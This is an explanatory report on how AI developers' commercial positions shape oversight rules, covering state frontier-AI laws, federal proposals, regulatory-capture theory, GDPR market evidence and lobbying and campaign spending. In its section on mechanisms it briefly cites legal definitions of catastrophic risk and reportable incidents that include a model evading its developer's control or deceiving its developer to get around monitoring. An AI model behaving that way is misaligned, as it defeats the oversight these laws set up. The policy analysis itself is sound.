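# How AI Companies' Commercial Positions Shape Which Oversight Mechanisms Get Built

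## Oversight mechanisms, the companies they bind and the rules in force

Companies that develop artificial intelligence help write the rules that bind them by publishing proposals, sending comments to agencies, lobbying and spending money on elections. They often want different rules from one another. In June 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published plans for a federal law. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on June 2, a government office would test the most capable models before release but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". Anthropic released its framework on June 10, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic (2026) argued that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it listed options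 from fines to bans on further releases.

The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, but their commercial positions may still explain the difference. Commercial position includes what a firm sells, how large it is, whether it releases its model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and which safety practices it already pays for. The difference may also come from sincere disagreement, since people who worry equally about AI can differ over how much power a new government office would use well. The explanation matters for safety because a useful check on developers may never be created if no influential company gains from it.

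### The mechanisms

An oversight mechanism is a specific tool that outsiders use to check or limit an AI developer. The simplest is the safety framework, a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Laws on the subject usually cover only catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

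What the government learns from incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. Illinois lists four kinds, and three of them involve actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights triggers a report only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's proposal would count the theft of weights as an incident even if no one is hurt.

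In an audit, outside professionals check whether a developer followed its own rules or the law. An independent evaluator tests the model itself or reviews the developer's risk assessment. The distinction matters because an auditor can truthfully certify that a company fully complied with a weak framework. In pre-release testing, an outside body, usually a government one, tests the model before the public can use it. In the United States that body has mostbeen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Its findings could serve as private advice, a public report or a condition of release, and only the last would let the government block a release.

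Liability makes developers pay in court for harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand. It requires no inspector, but someone has to suffer the harm and then prove what caused it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

A threshold determines which companies these mechanisms bind. Most laws on frontier models base it on compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares this to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in American state laws and 10^25, a tenth as much, for the European Union's strictest duties. Compute is easy to count, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold,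 as critics of SB 1047 pointed out, may come to cover ordinary models as the technology advances and miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

### The companies

The burden a mechanism places on a company is roughly its compliance gap, the difference between what the company already does and what the rule requires. Closed-model laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models by subscription or metered use and keep the weights private. Their gap on paperwork is small because they already publish safety frameworks and a long report with each major model. Illinois accepts such a report in place of a separate filing. Audits would be a greater burden, since outsiders would read unredacted internal documents. A power to block releases could be the greatest burden, because a delay would hold up the product that brings in most of their revenue.

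Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can absorb the same burdens more easily. AI supports their larger businesses in advertising, cloud computing and office software, and an auditor's fee is small relative to their revenue. They also cannot use a small AI unit to avoid the rules, because the Illinois revenue test counts a developer "together with its affiliates". Liability is a greater concern for these platforms, because a wealthy company is an attractive defendant. A rule that covered the hosts of models as well as their developers would also affect a platform's cloud business, which rents out models that other firms trained. The categories overlap, since Google trains its own frontier models and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

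Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba do this, as Meta did with its Llama models. They earn money from hosting, support or related businesses. A safety framework costs them about what it costs a closed laboratory of the same size, but other mechanisms suit them poorly. Anthropic's list of remedies includes an order to restrict access to a model already in use. A closed laboratory can comply by switching the model off, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, because a government cannot stop one afterwards. Liability is also a problem, since a developer could face claims over a version that someone else altered.

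Most AI startups build applications on models that other companies trained and stay far below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so the frontier laws impose no direct costs on them. Their investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still have reason to consider the laws' future effects, because one of their companies may want to train a frontier model and would then face costs that do not fall with its sales. Some duties already apply regardless of revenue. In Illinois, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents.

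No mechanism on the list binds Nvidia or the other chip makers, whose processors developers train on. They have an indirect interest, since a rule that slows training or discourages new entrants also reduces demand for chips. Export controls bind them directly and can set them against their own customers. OpenAI's blueprint urges policymakers to strengthen those controls and close loopholes, which would reduce chip makers' sales abroad and cost OpenAI very little.

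Hospitals, medical-device makers and banks mostly buy AI or build it into their own products, and they already answer to regulators for the results. Laws on frontier developers may even save them work, since they can show those regulators the documents that developers produce to comply. Rules on the use of AI cost them more and can duplicate duties they already have.

### The rules as of December 2026

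Three American states have enacted laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. All three set the same compute threshold and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
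| New York RAISE Act | Same lines | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; filings on ownership | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same lines | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties on these models apply since August 2025 |
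| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Follow detailed commitments that serve to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| US executive order | Frontier developers that volunteer | Share models with the government before release for security assessment | Issued June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; heavier duties for large ones | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; review by a licensed outside body every six months | Published June 2026; revised frontier part introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act |

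The state laws are very similar, and the gaps between them show which mechanisms lawmakers found hardest to enact. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, and New York has no whistleblower protections. Fines are small compared with the companies' revenues. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The federal draft would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation lasts.

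The same draft would override, or preempt, state law. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though their laws on the use of AI would stand. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the clause as probably affecting the three laws at the top of the table most. It would ease the rules on frontier developers but do little for a hospital or a bank. Illinois prepared for federal action by letting a developer declare that it will follow a federal rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict, including on audits.

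The executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating frontier models, while OpenAI wanted the civilian CAISI to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Participation is voluntary, but the government also has older powers not designed for AI. On June 12, two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and the Institute for Law & AI described the result as a de facto licensing regime. The Commerce Department partially restored access to a related model, Mythos 5, on June 26 after two weeks of negotiation, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

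### How a rule is made

A rule usually starts as a bill, and companies can press for changes while lawmakers draft and amend it, or ask a governor or president to veto it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, convened a group of experts and a year later signed SB 53, which staff of the California Legislature described as "much narrower than its predecessor". In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a draft to collect comments before introducing it. The comments had some effect. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and strong audit provisions.

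After a bill passes, an agency may still have to settle the details. Under the federal draft, for example, the Commerce Department would decide which changes to a model are "substantial" enough to trigger a new report. Agencies commonly invite written comments, which they collect in a file called a docket, and firms with legal staff can answer every invitation. Standards bodies fill in the technical detail through committees whose members often work for the companies concerned. Illinois requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so the industry helps define its own obligation. Companies and investors can also fund election campaigns for or against the people who write bills. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no step after the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. If Congress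 does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that voters elect in November 2026.

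## How the cost of complying turns into a policy position

Companies can try to influence a bill at each of those stages, but it is hard to predict from the bill alone whether a given company will support or oppose it. Some companies ask for rules even though complying with them costs money, and economists have been trying to explain why for more than fifty years.

### Why a company would want a rule

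The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971), which argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. Governments can lawfully coerce people and companies can't, so an industry might want to use that power to get cash subsidies, hold back substitute products, fix prices or keep out new rivals. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on new rivals to cash subsidies, because new firms would soon enter and take a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also described how Texas and Louisiana regulated trucking in the early 1930s. They limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served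 only one.

Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers could therefore result from the political strength of small firms and their investors, even without generosity from large companies.

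Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single body with a single interest. AI companies want different things from one another, so there has to be a reason for one of them to back a rule that burdens all of them. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, supplied one. They were writing about antitrust, and their question was how a dominant firm could hurt competitors without the losses that come with cutting its own prices. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. Something then raises costs across the industry. The small firms produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more, sell more or both. It comes out ahead if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its own average cost. That rise in price is

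rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where *e* measures how readily customers stop buying when the price goes up, *f* measures how readily the small firms change their output, and *s* is the dominant firm's market share. Suppose that *e* is 0.5, *f* is 1 and *s* is one half. The bottom of the fraction is then 2, so a rule that adds $10 to rivals' cost per unit lets the dominant firm charge $5 more, and it profits if its own cost rises by less than $5. If the dominant firm already has nearly the whole market, the gain almost disappears, because there is little rival output left to displace.

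The strategy of raising rivals' costs doesn't require a price war, and it works even if no rival goes out of business. The dominant firm may also deliberately raise its own costs. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for the dominant ones, which relied more on machinery. Their example closest to AI policy is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm virtually nothing.

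A company that wants such a standard still has to persuade lawmakers, and it can rarely do so by talking about its profits. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how a more respectable argument can come from a group with moral reasons to support the same rule. Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected businesses to welcome his attacks on wasteful ones. But industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared this to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal sellers were closed.

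Yandle returned to the idea in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), observing that the details of a regulation usually win over the self-interested party, while the general principle may matter most to the campaigners. Bootleggers would have supported a ban on legal Sunday sales of alcohol, but not a ban on Sunday drinking. The 1977 Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, which would otherwise have lost business to cleaner western coal. Yandle regarded certain details as clues that both parties were at work, including rules that name a technology instead of a result, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and clauses that exempt whatever already exists.

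The companies discussed so far gain from strict rules, but companies can also gain by weakening them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, and they believe it accounts for much of the alarm about industry influence in recent decades. In one of their examples, preemption, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms will find it easier to unite behind weaker rules than behind barriers to entry, because lower costs benefit all of them, while a barrier helps some firms at the expense of others.

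Stigler's paper is closely associated with the idea of regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in an essay on the paper, found that he never used the phrase in it. Critics now apply the term to almost any influence they dislike. Carpenter and Moss define it narrowly, as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but leaves it worth having. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and found more worry about weak rules than strict ones. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from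 industry influence. Under either definition, a company that successfully lobbies for a rule that serves the public interest has not engaged in capture.

### A model of the compliance gap

In a simple model, let C be a company's compliance gap in dollars and G the profit it gains because the rule raises its rivals' costs. A company that cares only about profit supports the rule when G is greater than C.

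Suppose a rule requires a safety framework, incident-reporting staff and a yearly audit, which together cost $20 million a year regardless of the company's size. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented figures, per year | Large laboratory | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of everything the rule requires | $20 million | $20 million |
| Already spent on the same practices | $18 million | $0 |
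| Compliance gap (C) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Gap as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 20% |

If the startup was making a profit of $15 million a year before the rule, it now loses $5 million a year. It gives up training its own models, and its customers go elsewhere. If 30% of its sales, or $30 million, move to the large laboratory, and the laboratory keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving those customers, G is $12 million. The laboratory is $10 million a year better off after paying its own $2 million, so it would support the rule even if it thought the audits were useless.

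The result depends heavily on whether the startup gives up. If it had been making $25 million, it would still make $5 million under the rule and would stay in business. It would also have little reason to raise its prices, because an audit costs the same whether the company serves a thousand customers or a million. The laboratory would win no customers and would be $2 million poorer. Salop and Scheffman's formula deals with costs that rise with each unit sold. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, so did most of the early theory. Frontier safety rules mostly impose fixed costs, which help the large company only if they drive a rival out or stop one from entering.

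Under the model, a company that already follows a practice should be willing to see it become law, since its C is close to zero and even a small gain outweighs that cost. The company should also care about the wording, because a small change in the required format or deadline could open a gap between its practice and the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi saw something similar in the American rules on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi presumed that the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss, who quote him, point out that inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing American law would explain the firms' silence equally well.

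Newcomers should want a threshold set above their own size, because it cuts the startup's gap, G, from $20 million to zero. This also removes the large laboratory's reason for wanting the rule, so a laboratory that cared only about profit would oppose the exemption or lose interest in the bill. The three state laws already exempt small developers from the heavier duties, so a large laboratory can gain little from them at a startup's expense. It could still gain at the expense of another large developer with a wider gap.

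Some oversight mechanisms cost every vendor more than it could win back from competitors. Suppose the government held each new model for a month of testing, and the delay cost a large laboratory $100 million in sales and a startup $1 million. Even if the startup closed and the laboratory gained $12 million in profit as a result, the laboratory would still be far behind. No developer that cared only about profit would sponsor such a rule, so it would need backing from people outside the industry or from a company with other motives.

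However, companies that sell compliance, such as auditors, gain from rules that cost every developer money. A developer may also back a test that it expects to pass quickly while its rivals are delayed. Salop and Scheffman showed that even an equal rise in everyone's costs can increase profits in an industry protected by barriers to entry, if the cost of each extra unit rises by more than the average cost and customers have few alternatives. A required safety check on every query might meet those conditions, but a yearly audit would not, because it doesn't raise the cost of an extra query.

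Nearly every developer should also gain from a looser rule, since nearly every developer has some gap between its practices and what a rule would require. Trade associations need their members to agree, so they can be expected to press for lighter duties or for preemption even while individual members promote their own practices. A large laboratory could reasonably want both preemption and a rule based on its own practices. A federal law that copied those practices and overrode stricter state laws would keep the laboratory's gap near zero and stop the states from widening it.

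### What the GDPR did to the market for web tools

The frontier AI laws are too new to test the model. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators began enforcing on May 25, 2018. It limits how firms may collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and social media buttons. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors when it loads a page, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded the vendors each time.

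One week after enforcement began, the websites had cut their ties to vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of that increase. The increase came mainly from vendors that handle personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it. It did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites, not their visitors, made the choice. Websites may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed safer if a regulator investigated. By the end of the year, more than twice as many sites used vendors of privacy tools.

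Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, when both the number of vendors websites used and overall market concentration had returned to their levels before the law. In advertising, though, websites had cut their ties to vendors by 24% at first and were still 6% below the old level, and the market remained 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators criticised the advertising industry more than once in that period but fined no one in it until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. The later figures are less certain than those from the first week, because use of vendors had been growing for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. They did not observe prices, so they cannot say whether customers paid more. Peukert and colleagues, whose work they discuss, also found higher concentration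 and a dominant role for Google, using data collected from the United States.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, compares EU firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. The EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%. The researchers estimate that the law made data 22% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. The burden may still be uneven, since surveys cited by MIT Sloan put the cost of complying at $1.7 million or more, even for small and midsize firms.

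The evidence supports one part of the model, that a costly rule can move customers towards the largest suppliers, but it is doubtful how far this applies to AI. The GDPR covered a vast number of businesses, while the frontier laws put their main duties on a handful of rich ones. A website can drop a small vendor in an afternoon, whereas a company that has built its software around one AI model may take longer to switch. Most importantly, frontier AI would be concentrated even without regulation. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training one is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap. A newcomer that cannot pay for the training run is shut out before it has to pay for an audit. The frontier laws could matter more for a company that can barely afford to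 train at that scale.

The mechanism among websites may carry over to AI better than the numbers do. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier has the same reason to prefer a well-known company with its paperwork in order, and that preference would favour large laboratories even if the law exempted small ones.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), law professor Gregory Dickinson takes the worry about concentration much further. He argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench the incumbents who help shape them, and that courts should mostly handle AI with the general law on harm, fraud and contracts. The GDPR results give this argument some support, though the recovery within months and the size exemptions in the frontier laws weaken it. The general law also acts mainly after someone has suffered harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe.

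Google and Facebook gained market share from the GDPR, but none of these results show that they wanted it, since a company can gain from a law it opposed.

### Telling concern from strategy

Suppose a laboratory sincerely believes a careless rival could release a model that kills thousands of people. It would probably start testing its own models and publish a safety framework before any law required it, which would shrink its compliance gap. It would then lose some sales to rivals that skipped the tests, and it would ask the government to require the same tests of everyone. A laboratory that wanted only to keep newcomers out would make the same request, possibly in the same words.

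Let V be the value that a company puts on the public benefit of a rule, measured by what it would pay to have it. The company supports the rule when G plus V is greater than C. From its support we can infer that the sum is large enough, but not how much of it is G. The small gap doesn't tell us either, since a company may have a small gap precisely because its V is high. So even strong evidence that companies favour their own practices as law cannot settle why they do.

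Carpenter and Moss warn against filling this gap with suspicion, because anything looks suspicious if one considers only motive. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who notes that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so finding winners does not prove capture. They would require anyone claiming capture to present a model of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused part of the shift.

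Wei and colleagues point out that companies sometimes allege regulatory capture when it suits them. A firm that wants no rule has a reason to call a proposed one a plot by its larger competitors. People with no commercial stake also make the charge. In the newspaper column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business has no need to capture regulations that it created.

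Outsiders can learn something about a company's motive from cases where G and V point in different directions. One way to find them is to ask whether the company backs rules that would bind it at least as tightly as its rivals. Support from OpenAI or Anthropic for a law requiring published safety frameworks is almost no evidence of motive, since both already publish them. OpenAI's support for tighter chip export controls is also weak evidence, because the cost falls on chip makers. Anthropic's request for a way to block dangerous releases is better evidence of concern, since the government could block Anthropic's own releases too. It is still not conclusive, because a company may expect the government to block its competitors more often than itself.

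Another test is whether a company keeps its position when its C rises or its G falls. If its beliefs haven't changed, a sincere supporter should mostly keep its position, while a strategic one should drift away from it. Anthropic faced something like this when the government forced Fable 5 off the market. If it continues to ask for a power to block releases, that is evidence of sincerity. The same test works on opponents of regulation. If a startup fights a rule in the name of competition, then supports strict standards for newcomers once it has grown past the threshold, there is good reason to suspect that its position follows its commercial interests. But people do change their minds honestly, especially about a technology that changes this fast, so a single reversal proves little.

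A third check is whether a company will accept an exemption for small rivals. The exemption removes the part of G that comes from burdening startups, so a company that still wants the rule must want it for some other reason. This check is weaker than it seems, because a laboratory whose real competitors are other giants loses nothing by accepting the exemption, and a sincere laboratory might refuse it because a small developer's model could be as dangerous as its own. If a company says it refuses because it fears dangerous models, it should accept a threshold based on what a model can do, even if small developers of harmless models then escape the rule entirely.

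Yandle's clues about wording help here. A company that cares about the result should accept any method that achieves it, including a rival's cheaper one. If it insists on its own procedure, or wants its existing models exempted while new ones face the full rule, it probably cares about the procedure instead. Even then, the explanation may be innocent, since people tend to trust the methods they know.

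A bill's details can test its opponents in the same way. Investors and open-weight developers often object that a rule would crush startups. If they drop their opposition once the bill exempts startups, the objection was probably sincere, or at least it was the one that mattered. If they still oppose a bill that binds only the largest companies, they have some other reason, which may be a good one, such as a fear that the threshold will later be lowered.

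## What lobbying records and comment letters show

Any test of a company's motives has to start with what the company asked for, and federal lobbying disclosures show this only in part. Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter who paid for the lobbying, roughly how much it cost and which subjects it covered. They don't have to disclose whether they wanted a bill to pass, fail or change, so the reports are much better evidence of effort than of positions.

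### Lobbying disclosures

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, explains how filers describe what they lobbied on. Each filer picks a broad issue area from a fixed list, which includes taxes, trade and defence, and then adds details in its own words. Companies that lobby on AI choose one of these areas and mention AI in the details. Some descriptions are vague. For example, a company that wants more electricity for its data centres may write only that it lobbied on energy infrastructure.

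Filers also name the parts of government they contacted. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). They lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

The table shows what six companies spent on lobbying that quarter and some of the subjects they listed the quarter before. The subjects come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the sums for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

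| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 | Some subjects listed, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Data privacy, encryption, children's online safety, copyright, chips |
| Google | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents, cloud computing |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Its dispute with the Pentagon, national security, export controls, energy infrastructure |
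| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Changes to export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing |

Anthropic and Nvidia both list export controls in their lobbying filings. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls on advanced chips, and Nvidia sells the chips, but the filings don't show that the two companies disagree. Each filing also gives only one total for all of a company's lobbying. Meta's $5.99 million covers privacy and children's safety as well as AI, so the filing doesn't show how much Meta spent trying to influence the rules for frontier developers.

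Meta reported spending $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The figures for the AI companies are less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. But the second-quarter sums in the table total only $4.4 million, and 23% growth would bring that to about $5.4 million. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report on the same filings, gives nearly $6 million. The counts may differ in how they treat payments to outside lobbying firms. Both reports show spending rising quickly, and by POGO's count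 the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The rising totals are not a reliable measure of spending against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the same article notes that the companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the second quarter, and its June proposal was the stricter of the two. Some of Anthropic's money probably went towards a law that would regulate it more strictly, though the filings can't confirm that or show how much.

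### The number of lobbyists

Another way to measure lobbying effort is to count lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady searched five years of filings to the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table in the second quarter of 2026.

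These numbers include anyone who reported an AI issue even once, so a lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. But the search missed filings with vague descriptions and work that doesn't count as lobbying, such as taking part in the meetings where electricity regulators and grid operators decide how data centres connect to the grid.

Most of the clients were businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies in every industry, had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, the tax-software company Intuit 51 and Amazon 48. Because one lobbyist may work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients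 made up the rest.

Tanglis and O'Grady believe that this growth "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't establish that, because companies also hire more lobbyists when they think Congress is about to act, so the prospect of legislation could have caused some of the growth. Corporate clients also don't all want the same thing. The Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, about as much as Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Government. The association wants strong copyright protection, which would make it harder for AI companies to train on music.

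Companies also lobby through trade associations, which report the spending under their own names. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. As the model in the previous section predicts, the association represents them on a subject where they agree, since both need data centres. Counting only the spending that the companies report would therefore leave out part of their lobbying, probably the part on which they agree most.

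### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 29, 2026) found that they had given more than $180 million to campaign groups ahead of the November midterms. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and some went to "dark money" groups. The real total is probably higher because dark money groups don't have to disclose their donors.

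Campaign Legal Center compares the strategy to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections for several years to avoid strict oversight. The comparison fits some of these donors better than others. The $180 million total combines donations from people and companies that want different laws, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation. Donations to campaign groups still reveal more than lobbying filings, because the groups have to choose which candidates to help.

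The industry's campaign spending does not seem to have produced a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups favouring safety rules had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much either side's money mattered. Campaign money can also work without winning elections, because a lawmaker who expects a well-funded opponent may quietly drop a bill, which election results would not show.

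### What commenters submit as evidence

Comment letters come closer than lobbying records to showing what a company wants, because the writer has to make an argument and usually signs the letter. Federal agencies post most of these letters online. Researchers have used them to look for what law professor Wendy Wagner called information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical information than others can match or an agency can easily check.

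*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that commenters gave to US agencies on AI. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of agency notices, and selected 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. From the 13,698 comments in these dockets, the researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from letter-writing campaigns and files they could not read as text. Of the remaining 2,664 comments, 709 came from businesses, the largest group.

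They then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every citation, including links, footnotes and reference list entries. They checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the kind, and about a fifth of what it returned did not match the hand-marked set. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types by affiliation.

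Longer comments cite more sources, so the main comparison controls for length. It also adjusts for how often each organisation comments and for some dockets attracting more citations. In comments of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities nearly ten. The table shows the results by type of commenter, including the share of cited works that came from the commenter's own organisation.

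| Type of commenter | Citations at equal length, compared with business | Share of cited works that were their own | Share of their own cited works that were preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Government | 2.15 times | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
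| Individual | 0.62 times | not given | not given |

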